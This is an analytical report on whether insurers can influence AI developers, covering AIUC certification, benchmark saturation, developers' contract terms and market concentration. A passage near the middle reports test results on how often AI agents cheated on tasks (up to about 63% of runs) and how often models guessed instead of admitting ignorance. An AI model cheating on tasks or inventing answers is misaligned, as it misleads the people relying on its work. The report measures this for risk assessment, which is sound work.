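AIUC has a financial interest in this argument, as it acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board, and so do its investors. Labenz told listeners that he had invested in the company, and Fortune (2025) reported that its first $15 million funding round included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports a later round of $40 million.

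Zeltser's main worry is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders answer that AIUC's pay for arranging insurance depends on the insurers' profit, so a careless certificate would cost AIUC money. How much protection that gives depends on where AIUC's income comes from. Suppose a vendor pays $100,000 for a certificate and $40,000 for a policy, and AIUC receives up to 20% of the premium if claims are low. AIUC then earns $100,000 from the certificate and has at most $8,000 at risk on the policy. Kvist's other argument, that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, is probably stronger.

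AIUC-1 may also be gaining some outside authority. Zeltser noted that AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, governs SOC 2, the report software companies commonly use to show their security is sound. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

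### Links between insurers and developers

According to its founders and the press, AIUC's customers and its partners in developing the standard include Lovable, ElevenLabs, the customer-support companies Ada and Intercom, the coding company Cognition and the image company Recraft. Some of them train their own models, but none is a frontier developer. Dattani said the same approach could apply to foundation models in the future.

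Anthropic has close ties to AIUC. Mann invested in the company, Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer was deeply involved in shaping AIUC-1, and Neely describes one of AIUC's founders as Anthropic's first product hire. These ties may help AIUC write better tests, but they also give a developer some say over what an insurer asks of the developer's customers, which is the reverse of insurers influencing developers.

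Developers may still need to meet the standard for their own products. Kvist pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an agent made up of models, tools and integrations, much like the products AIUC already certifies. If a bank required a certificate from every coding agent, Anthropic would need one to compete with Cognition or Lovable. A failed test might then have more effect than it would on a vendor, because Anthropic can change the model as well as the filters around it. Changing the model would benefit every other customer that uses it, but Anthropic could choose to fix only Claude Code.

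Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer insurance for AI risks to Google's cloud customers through an arrangement with Google. It isn't clear whether any of the three examined Google's models first. They may not have needed to, because an insurer can set a cloud customer's premium based on its security settings, size and industry, and accept the model as it is. If the insurers required tests of the models as a condition of coverage, they would have more influence than the bank's insurer has, because Google wants its customers to be able to get insurance and could negotiate with the insurers directly.

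### Can insurers tell models apart?

In a June 2026 report, Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, raised serious doubts about whether insurers can price the risk from models with restricted access. The report started from Anthropic's Mythos, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic released it only to vetted partners. Pocock's *Anthropic's Fourth Way* introduces the report by asking what happens when the people who normally evaluate models can't get access to the most capable ones. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re argues that insurers would be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which usually leads to higher premiums, narrower cover or both.

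The access problem has since shrunk for ordinary buyers. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, but Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is generally available. Independent testers can therefore examine the version that the bank's vendor would buy.

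Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, is harder to dismiss. The best models score so close to the maximum on several benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. Global Reinsurance also reports a warning that benchmarks increasingly shape how developers build their models, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. A model that knows a lot of science may still misread an instruction or invent a refund policy.

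But tests of behaviour can show very large differences. Gallagher Re itself mentioned one such test, the Omniscience Index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, as a sign of progress. The index uses factual questions to record what a model does when it lacks the answer. The firm published results for recent models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

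| Model | Runs in which it cheated (Gray Swan) | Guesses when it couldn't answer correctly (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

These gaps are easily large enough for an insurer to notice, but they don't identify one safe model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models that Gray Swan tested, yet it has the highest guessing rate in the table. The guessing rate probably matters more for an agent that answers mortgage questions, while cheating may matter more for a coding agent that works alone overnight. An insurer would have to choose tests to suit each product.

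Models from the same provider can also behave very differently, so the provider's name is of limited use to an insurer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, but an insurer that asked only for the "base model provider" couldn't distinguish a customer using one from a customer using the other. It would need to know the exact model and probably the settings too, since Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

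Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing models. Gallagher Re noted that running Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. At that price, an insurer could test 20 models for about $100,000, or $10 for each of 10,000 policies. It would have to repeat the tests often, though, because new models can come out within the year that a policy typically lasts. By October, four months after Gallagher Re's report, Artificial Analysis was publishing results for Claude Opus 5.5.

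### From a test score to an expected loss

To turn a guessing rate into a premium, the insurer has to know how often the agent faces questions the model can't answer, how many wrong answers get past the vendor's filters, how many of those lead to a claim, and what each claim costs.

Suppose the bank's agent answers a million questions a year and the model lacks the right answer to 20,000 of them. One model guesses wrongly half the time, which produces 10,000 wrong answers, and a more cautious model guesses wrongly 10% of the time, which produces 2,000. The vendor's filter catches 90% of these, leaving 1,000 or 200. If one in a hundred of the remaining wrong answers leads to a claim of $5,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year with the first model and $10,000 with the second. A better filter changes the result as follows:

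| | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Model guesses wrongly 50% of the time | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Model guesses wrongly 10% of the time | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The worse model with the better filter has half the expected loss of the better model with the worse filter. An insurer that gave a discount for the cautious model without checking the filter would reward the customer with the higher expected loss. This is a good argument for AIUC's practice of testing the whole agent.

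The least certain number in the example is the share of wrong answers that lead to a claim. If it is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, every figure in the table falls by 99%, and with the weaker filter the cautious model saves $400 a year instead of $40,000. No test of a model can supply that number. It has to come from claims, and insurers have few of those so far. (The example also assumes that both models lack the same 20,000 answers. A model that knows more would have fewer occasions to guess, which the guessing rate by itself doesn't show.)

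Insurers also need to know whether their customers will have losses at the same time. Pocock told Reinsurance News that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it can expect to pay about $10 million every year. If all the customers use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes every customer to lose $1 million, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

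Such an insurer might prefer its customers to be spread across three or four reasonably good models rather than all using the safest one, even if their average losses were slightly higher, because a single fault would then do less damage to the insurer. A developer that made its model much safer than the others would win some business from this insurer's customers, but the insurer would have a reason to stop recommending the model once too many of them used it.

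## What do developers agree to in their contracts?

The contract between the bank's vendor and the developer determines whether the vendor can get prompt notice of faults in the model or compensation for wrong answers. Developers publish their standard contracts, and a small vendor that signs up online gets those terms. Larger customers can sometimes negotiate different terms.

### The standard terms compared

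Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its Claude models directly. OpenAI has a similar Services Agreement, and Google Cloud (2025) has general terms for all its services, including the Gemini models. Microsoft is relevant mainly because it resells other companies' models. Its general terms are in each customer's licensing agreement, so the table has a dash where the answer depends on that agreement or related documents.

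A liability cap limits how much a supplier must pay its customer. A warranty is a promise about how well a product works. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs from a specified kind of claim.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud (October 2025) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | – |
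| Warranty | None on accuracy | Service matches its documentation; none on accuracy | None on content or errors | – |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims, uncapped | Intellectual property claims, uncapped | Intellectual property claims, uncapped | Some intellectual property claims over output |
| Audit rights | None | A copy of the latest security audit report, once a year | None | – |
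| Notice of model changes | None | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service or breaking an interface, with exceptions | – |
| Notice of incidents | None | None | None | – |

"None" refers to the main agreement. All three companies also have a data processing addendum, a separate document about personal data. Promises to report data leaks usually appear there. If someone stole the voiceprints of the bank's customers, the addendum might require the developer to tell the vendor. The addendum is unlikely to help if the model starts giving wrong answers about mortgages, because no personal data has leaked.

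The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, gives the same cap in its machine-generated summary of OpenAI's newer agreement, dated January 2026. Microsoft is commonly said to have this cap too, and it may well, but its AI terms don't confirm it. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a review by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, quotes a clause on search data that refers to the liability limits in the customer's volume licensing agreement.

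The caps also have exceptions. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and Google Cloud's doesn't apply to fraud. Anthropic's standard terms exempt only indemnities, though the cap applies only as far as the law allows.

### What the bank's vendor could recover

Suppose the vendor pays a developer $2 million a year, and wrong answers from the model cost the vendor $15 million in claims from banks. Under a twelve-month cap, the vendor could recover at most $2 million. A smaller vendor that paid $20,000 for the model could recover at most $20,000, however large its loss. All three standard agreements also generally exclude lost profits.

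But the vendor may not have a claim. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that its models' answers are accurate, and requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for judging whether an answer is accurate enough for their purpose. So a wrong answer about a mortgage probably doesn't break any promise either company made.

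OpenAI's warranty that the service will match its documentation is more useful to a customer. If the documentation stated that a model invented answers less than 1% of the time, and the true rate was 10%, the vendor would have a plausible claim, up to the cap. This gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about what it documents, so its lawyers might be reluctant to provide more detailed safety documentation if an insurer asked for it.

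The caps would matter more to a developer if one fault harmed many customers. If 10,000 customers each paid $2 million a year, together they could recover at most $20 billion, a full year's revenue from them. They would still have to show that the developer had broken a promise or a legal duty.

A cap binds only the parties to the contract. The mortgage customer never agreed to it, so she could sue the developer for her full loss. But the bank's contract would usually limit what an insurer could recover from a supplier after paying the bank's claim.

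### Notice and inspection

In the earlier example, the bank's insurer wanted to hear of any serious fault in the model within three days. No promise in the three main agreements would let the vendor guarantee this. OpenAI's promise to announce updates that materially reduce functionality comes closest, and it gives the customer five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model slightly more likely to guess would probably not count as a material reduction.

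Google Cloud gives much longer notice, twelve months, but this mainly protects customers from losing a service they have built on. Google needn't give that notice if it replaces the service with a materially similar one, and two versions of a model could do the same job through the same interface but differ a good deal in how often they mislead people.

Developers provide security reports. Anthropic makes certifications and audit reports, including SOC 2 reports, available to customers. OpenAI's annual report is also about security. These reports matter to a cyber insurer but are of little help in pricing the risk of wrong mortgage advice.

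Even passing on a report can be difficult. OpenAI treats its audit reports as confidential, and customers may share them only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need to know. Neither an insurer nor the bank obviously belongs to any of these groups, so the vendor would probably need OpenAI's permission to give either of them the report. OpenAI would lose very little by agreeing, so insurers could realistically expect to get this permission if they asked for it.

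### The obligations that run downstream

Customers promise more in these contracts than developers do. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, customers must indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims related to the customer's application or to the model's output. The twelve-month cap doesn't apply to this promise. If the mortgage customer sued OpenAI directly, the vendor might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without limit.

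Google Cloud also requires customers to give an uncapped indemnity for claims arising from their applications. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims related to the data that customers and their users put in, and to uses that break Anthropic's rules, but doesn't specifically mention output or applications.

An insurer could use this difference when setting a price. A vendor that has promised to pay a developer's damages is a worse risk than one that hasn't, even if both use equally good models. A lawyer can compare two indemnity clauses in an afternoon, while finding out which model gives better mortgage advice takes repeated testing. Insurers might therefore find it easier to press for fairer contracts than for safer models.

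Developers also set rules for how customers use their models. Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, and customers must answer its reasonable questions about what they are doing. Google Cloud may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make users of its agent features responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them properly.

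An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and put strong technical limits on inputs and outputs. SAMexpert reports that in June 2026 Microsoft extended its current code of conduct to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, its AI platform, including models from other companies.

So developers and cloud companies already do some of what regulation by insurance is supposed to do. They make vendors test their products and keep safeguards on, and they can cut off vendors that refuse. These requirements may make the bank's agent safer, but the developer still decides how carefully to build the model.

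### Buying through a cloud service or a vendor

The same model can come with different promises depending on who sells it. When Microsoft first offered Claude inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, in September 2025, customers had to accept Anthropic's separate terms. McCann (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, reported that this would change on 7 January 2026. Anthropic became Microsoft's subcontractor for processing data, and Microsoft now applies its own terms and copyright indemnity to Claude in that product.

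By contrast, businesses that bought Claude through Google's cloud under terms from 2024 contracted directly with Anthropic (2024). Google Cloud's (2026) list of services covered by its indemnity for AI output, dated April 2026, includes only Google's own foundation models, such as Gemini and Imagen. A vendor that used Claude through Google would therefore have needed to seek protection from Anthropic.

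Cloud companies pass some model makers' terms on to their customers. Microsoft attaches extra terms to image models from Black Forest Labs, which has the right to enforce them directly against Microsoft's customers. Software vendors do this too. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the vendor's customer to Anthropic's commercial terms. An insurer would need flow-down terms of this kind, but these ones impose the developer's demands on a customer such as a bank.

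The developer's promises to the vendor don't necessarily protect the bank. The software vendor IPsoft doesn't indemnify its customers against intellectual property claims over AI output, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A vendor with terms like these could have an indemnity from its developer for such claims without giving one to the bank. The bank's insurer would have to read the vendor's contract to find out whether the bank is covered.

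### How copyright indemnities spread

Copyright is the best example of buyers' worries changing what AI developers promise. In 2023 businesses wanted to use AI writing and coding tools but feared that the tools would reproduce other people's work. Directions on Microsoft (2023), an advisory firm, quotes Microsoft officials acknowledging some customers' worries about infringement claims. On 7 September Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against such claims, starting on 1 October.

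Microsoft soon extended the promise to the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, again citing customers' concerns. Google announced an indemnity on 12 October 2023 in *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables 2023). The indemnity covered claims about both Google's training data and its models' output, and Google Cloud customers got it without amending their contracts.

OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock had introduced some protection against copyright claims by the time Anthropic followed near the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's protection took effect on 1 January 2024 for customers who used its models directly, according to Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. That was less than four months after Microsoft's announcement. Once one large seller had made the promise, its rivals presumably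 didn't want to explain to customers why they wouldn't do the same.

The protection has conditions. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* set out what customers of its OpenAI service must do to keep it:

- They must instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright.
- They must test their product for copied material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report to show Microsoft if there is a claim.
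- For open-ended writing or coding, they must keep certain filters on, including one that detects protected material and one that detects attempts to trick the model.

Microsoft's customers normally get six months to adopt any new requirement. Much like an insurer, Microsoft covers a loss but can refuse to pay if the customer didn't take the required precautions.

OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant filter or safety feature. It also excludes output that the customer has changed or combined with other companies' products, which could be a serious gap for a vendor whose business is combining the model with its own software. Indemnities often don't cover free use or early versions. Google's indemnity for output applies only to paid use, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, while Microsoft excludes early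 access previews. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) asked whether Google's offer was "pure hype", and pointed out that both Google and Microsoft made protection depend on the customer's use of their safeguards.

OpenAI's earlier agreement, the *Business Terms*, expressly covered claims about training data. The May 2025 agreement covers claims that "the Services infringe" and doesn't mention training data. The general wording may still cover those claims, but a customer would have to argue the point. Anthropic's current terms name training data.

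### Did insurers or safer models have anything to do with it?

Microsoft attributed its promise to customers' worries. Some of those customers may have been repeating questions from their insurers, but AI exclusions probably didn't prompt the promise, because ISO's forms came out almost two years after Microsoft announced it. Buyers seem to have changed these terms without much help from insurers.

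Whether the indemnities changed the models is less clear. They give developers a financial reason to reduce copying, because each developer pays if a customer loses a case. Microsoft also had to supply the filters that it required customers to use. But a filter can block copied text after a model has produced it, so the developer doesn't have to change how it trains the model. Models also differ greatly in how much copyrighted text researchers can extract from them, so the indemnities have evidently not brought the whole industry to one standard.

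The indemnity may even reduce the pressure that insurers put on developers. AIUC-1 lets a vendor meet its copyright requirement by relying on the model provider's contractual protection. This is reasonable for the insurer, since a rich developer will pay for the claim, but it gives the insurer less reason to ask how often the model copies copyrighted work.

### Would a developer pay for harmful answers?

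Copyright was a fairly easy risk for developers to accept. Authors and artists were already suing them directly, so they had to answer many of the same legal arguments anyway. An indemnity also usually lets the developer control the customer's defence. Developers chose the training data, whereas wrong mortgage advice depends much more on the vendor's instructions and the bank's documents, which the developer may never see.

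The possible cost of covering claims over harmful output is also much more uncertain than for copyright claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 customers faces a copyright claim each year and the average claim costs $5 million. A developer that covered these claims for 10,000 customers would pay about $5 million a year, or $500 per customer. If each customer instead had a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim over harmful output, the developer would pay about $500 million a year, or $50,000 per customer.

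A customer spending $2 million a year on the model might pay another $50,000 for that protection. But the true chance of a claim could be 0.1% or 5%, as in the underwriting example, so the annual cost could be anywhere from $50 million to $2.5 billion. The offer would also appeal most to careless customers, and a single fault could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

A developer could limit these risks with conditions, as Microsoft did for copyright. It might, for example, cover wrong answers only when the vendor used an approved filter and allowed the model to quote from checked documents. It could also cap the total payment or buy reinsurance. Munich Re backs vendors' accuracy guarantees, which shows that insurers will support a narrow promise about performance when they can measure it. A frontier developer might make such a promise for one well-defined product, but it seems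 very unlikely to offer a general indemnity for anything its model gets wrong.

### What large customers can negotiate

All three standard agreements allow for individual deals. With OpenAI, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard agreement, and most later updates to the agreement don't affect it. OpenAI also has a separate agreement for US government customers who buy through a reseller. Google Cloud's online terms don't apply to a customer that has signed a separate "offline" version. Anthropic and a customer can change that customer's terms by signing an amendment.

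The deals between developers and cloud companies may matter more, because a single deal can affect thousands of customers. Microsoft's commercial agreements with Anthropic may include provisions that aren't public, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft could have the right to be told about faults or to inspect Anthropic's work, and the bank's insurer wouldn't know.

An insurer can expect a vendor to obtain security reports and a conditional copyright indemnity, because developers already give these to ordinary customers. It shouldn't expect the standard terms to provide a warranty of accuracy, more than a year's fees in compensation for harmful answers, or a right to inspect how the developer trains and tests its models. It's harder to judge whether a vendor could get notice of faults. Notice would cost a developer much less than an indemnity, and a large bank might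 already have it in a signed contract. How much a customer can get also depends on its bargaining power and on what the law requires.

OpenAI's agreement makes such successes hard to copy, because neither side may make public statements about the agreement without the other's written permission. A bank that won three days' notice of faults couldn't freely announce it, so the next bank wouldn't know that OpenAI had agreed to it. An insurer with many large customers might learn of the term from their applications, if their confidentiality clauses let them share it, and then ask its other customers to seek the same notice.

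## Does the concentration of developers block the pressure?

Three developers receive most of the money that companies spend on models, so a bank or a vendor that wants better terms has few alternatives, which weakens its bargaining position. But insurers that want safer models have only a few companies to persuade.

### Who receives the money

Menlo Ventures' report on companies' AI spending, *2026* (2026), gives the latest estimates of each developer's share of spending on APIs, the connections through which a company's software sends requests to a model. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for the report in September, according to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

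An earlier survey of chief information officers, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, instead puts OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. a16z is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The Decoder, a news site, also reports the respondents' expectations for 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, API spending, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
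| Menlo, API spending, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| a16z respondents' forecast for 2026, all model spending | 18% | 53% | 18% |

In each investor's survey, the company it invested in comes first. The two firms asked different people about different kinds of spending, which could explain the difference without either having distorted its numbers. Still, the exact shares are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

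The surveys do agree that three developers have most of the market, 95% on Menlo's figures and 89% on the a16z forecast. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The three developers score about 4,070 on Menlo's latest figures and 3,460 on the forecast. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, any market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

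### How often customers switch

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked more than 150 technical leaders about their use of models. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, reports that only 11% of teams had switched providers in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither.

OpenAI's share in Menlo's figures fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. But in a market growing this fast, a developer can lose share without losing customers if most of the new spending goes to its competitors. Menlo estimates that companies' total spending on AI grew 5.4 times in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21% to 9%. So an insurer might have more effect on a company that is choosing its first model than on one that already has a working product.

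Customers often change models, even if they stay with one provider. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. A vendor that must retest its product when it upgrades to a new model could also test a rival developer's model, so an upgrade is a good time for an insurer to make a request.

Many companies also use models from more than one developer. In the a16z survey, 78% of respondents had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both. A company that already uses two developers' models can move work between them without first having to set up a new developer's models.

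Developers want to make it harder for customers to leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. According to the company's prospectus, Anthropic also offers lower prices to customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A customer with such a deal can't credibly threaten to leave until it ends.

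Most of Anthropic's revenue isn't locked in this way yet. By June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly four months of sales at the pace of the first half of the year. Many of its other contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

### Would an open-weight model help?

A customer can also switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented computers. Developers charge for text by the token, a piece of a word, and 岳 reports that open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, against $0.70 for closed ones. Menlo found that open models accounted for 19% of companies' usage in September but only 4% of their spending.

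In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and says some open models are just as good. But according to The Decoder, more than a third of the companies in the a16z survey preferred closed models, for reasons including data security and a shortage of staff who could run an open one.

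A bank might get a lower price from OpenAI by threatening to switch to an open model. It is less likely to get a promise about faults this way, because an open model usually comes with no such promise. The bank may also download the open model without paying its developer, who then loses no money when the bank stops using it. That developer is also likely to be in another country. Chinese models receive 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone receives 61%.

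An insurer might still like that a downloaded open model doesn't change unless the bank changes it. Last quarter's test results therefore still apply to that model, whereas they may not apply to a model that its developer runs and can update.

### Why a developer might ignore one customer

Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or about $32.6 billion a year. The hypothetical deployer that spends $2 million a year on a model would account for 0.006% of that. About 1,600 such deployers would make up a tenth.

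The three developers' standard contracts also have the same liability cap and no accuracy warranty. If an insurer asked for a higher cap or a warranty, the deployer couldn't get either by switching from one standard contract to another.

And a better model can easily be worth more than cheaper insurance. Suppose the deployer spends $10 million a year on staff who handle the enquiries its agent can't. If the most capable model reduced that work by 2%, it would save $200,000 a year, 25 times the $8,000 insurance discount in the earlier example. Menlo sums up the market by saying that spending follows capability, at least for now.

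Dependence can also make a customer reluctant to complain. A security company that relies on Anthropic's restricted Mythos model needs Anthropic's continued approval, so it isn't in a good position to press Anthropic on behalf of its own insurer.

### What each side loses by walking away

Negotiators judge bargaining power by each side's best alternative to a deal. If a vendor would lose a lot by leaving a developer, and the developer would lose little, the vendor has little power. A company's size matters only insofar as it affects those alternatives.

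Suppose a vendor's product brings in $3 million a year and the model costs it $2 million, which leaves $1 million. With the best rival model, which costs the same, the product would bring in $2.8 million. Switching would cost $300,000, so the vendor would have $500,000 left in the first year, $500,000 less than if it stayed. It won't switch for an $8,000 discount, and the developer can probably work this out.

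Now suppose the insurer refuses to renew the vendor's policy unless the developer promises to report faults promptly, and the vendor's customers buy only from insured suppliers. If the vendor stays without the promise, it loses the whole $1 million. Moving to the rival would let it keep $500,000, so its threat to leave is believable. If the developer makes $1 million a year from the account after running costs, it should make the promise as long as doing so costs less than that.

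This works only if the rival will make the promise. If both developers refuse, switching won't help the vendor, and it will look for a less demanding insurer.

The example also shows that a developer can have reason to make a promise to one customer, even if that customer provides a tiny share of its revenue. If a promise costs $50,000 a year and saves an account worth $1 million, it is worth making for a developer of any size. The developer's main worry is that other customers will ask for the same promise. At $50,000 each, 10,000 such promises would cost $500 million a year. But some promises cost little to extend to more customers. Once a developer has a system for reporting faults to one customer, it can send the same reports to all of them, whereas an indemnity costs more with every customer it covers.

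How much a developer loses when a customer leaves depends on how busy its computers are. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, according to Kahn, and owes much of that regardless of how much its customers use. If a customer paying $2 million left and the computers then sat idle, Anthropic would lose almost the whole $2 million, but it would lose very little if other customers were waiting for capacity.

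### The customers with the most power

Some customers are large enough to negotiate with a developer as equals. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each.

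The prospectus doesn't name those two. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, repeats a guess by some investors that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools for programmers. Both let users choose between several developers' models, so the company behind either one could quickly send a lot of work to a rival developer.

Cloud companies may have even more influence. Sales through Amazon and Google brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months. If either company required outside audits before reselling a model, Anthropic would have to take the requirement seriously. But both also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google sells competing models, so insurance would be a small part of any negotiation with Anthropic.

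The customers with the most power over developers are probably the ones that need insurance least. Amazon, like Anthropic, can pay for most of its own losses, and a policy of the size a small vendor buys would make no difference to it. A small vendor may need insurance to stay in business, but a developer can do without such a small customer.

The most useful customers for an insurer trying to influence developers may be companies that use AI heavily but are too small to cover a large lawsuit themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July. That is more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which spent about $12 or less per employee. An insurer with a few hundred heavy users among its customers could therefore matter more to a developer than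 one with 100,000 ordinary businesses.

### How having few developers could help insurers

An insurer that wanted every deployer to test its agent properly would have to deal with thousands of companies. To get better tests of the underlying models, it could deal with just three developers, which receive 95% of API spending according to Menlo's figures.

Concentration can also make a safety measure affordable. In the earlier example, extra tests cost a developer $10 million a year however many customers it had, and it recovered $4,000 from each deployer that received an insurance discount. The table divides 10,000 such deployers between developers according to Menlo's latest market-share figures, and compares the result with an imaginary market of 20 developers with equal shares.

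| Developer | Deployers | What it recovers | After paying for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 55% | 5,500 | $22 million | $12 million gain |
| OpenAI, 31% | 3,100 | $12.4 million | $2.4 million gain |
| Google, 9% | 900 | $3.6 million | $6.4 million loss |
| Each of 20 equal developers, 5% | 500 | $2 million | $8 million loss |

The two largest developers would gain from the tests, but in the market of 20 nobody would run them. All of the model's users also benefit from the better tests, insured or not.

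A developer might compete to be the easiest to insure. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than the 44% that gave price. "Security and safety" could mean little more than protecting customer data, and people may mention safety in a survey more readily than they pay for it. Still, the result suggests that buyers would consider good evidence from a developer that its model is secure and safe.

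Google looks like the most natural candidate. It has lost market share, so it has a lot to gain from a new selling point, and insurers already offer AI cover to its cloud customers. Its Gemini 4 Argon also guessed much less often than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the earlier comparison. Artificial Analysis published that result in October, after Menlo's survey, so we can't tell from Menlo's figures whether buyers care about it.

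### Few sellers can still compete

A concentrated market, meaning one with few sellers, can still be competitive if customers would leave for a better offer. Two petrol stations on opposite corners may compete for every driver, while a town's twenty dentists may hardly compete if patients never change dentist.

By that standard, the large developers compete quite hard. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices by roughly half. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a single year, which also suggests that no developer's position is secure.

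Developers compete on what buyers can see. A buyer notices the price at once and can judge a model's coding ability within a week, but it may never notice that one model is half as likely as another to have a rare, expensive fault. A developer that spends money on preventing such faults therefore has higher costs than its rivals, but no advantage that buyers can see. Lower prices also leave it less money to spend. The SnipVote summary estimates the effect of price cuts on Anthropic's revenue growth at about $600 million.

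Insurers could help by showing buyers, through a price or a certificate, how models differ in their faults. The number of developers therefore matters less than whether insurers can tell which models have fewer faults and whether buyers act on that information.

The small number of developers matters if they all refuse the same request. When there are only three, each can see that the other two offer no accuracy warranty and decide not to be the first, without any agreement between them. If there were twenty, one of the smaller ones would be more likely to offer the warranty to win customers. But once one developer makes a promise, the others seem to match it about as readily as they match a refusal. After Microsoft offered a copyright indemnity in 2023, its largest rivals followed within months.

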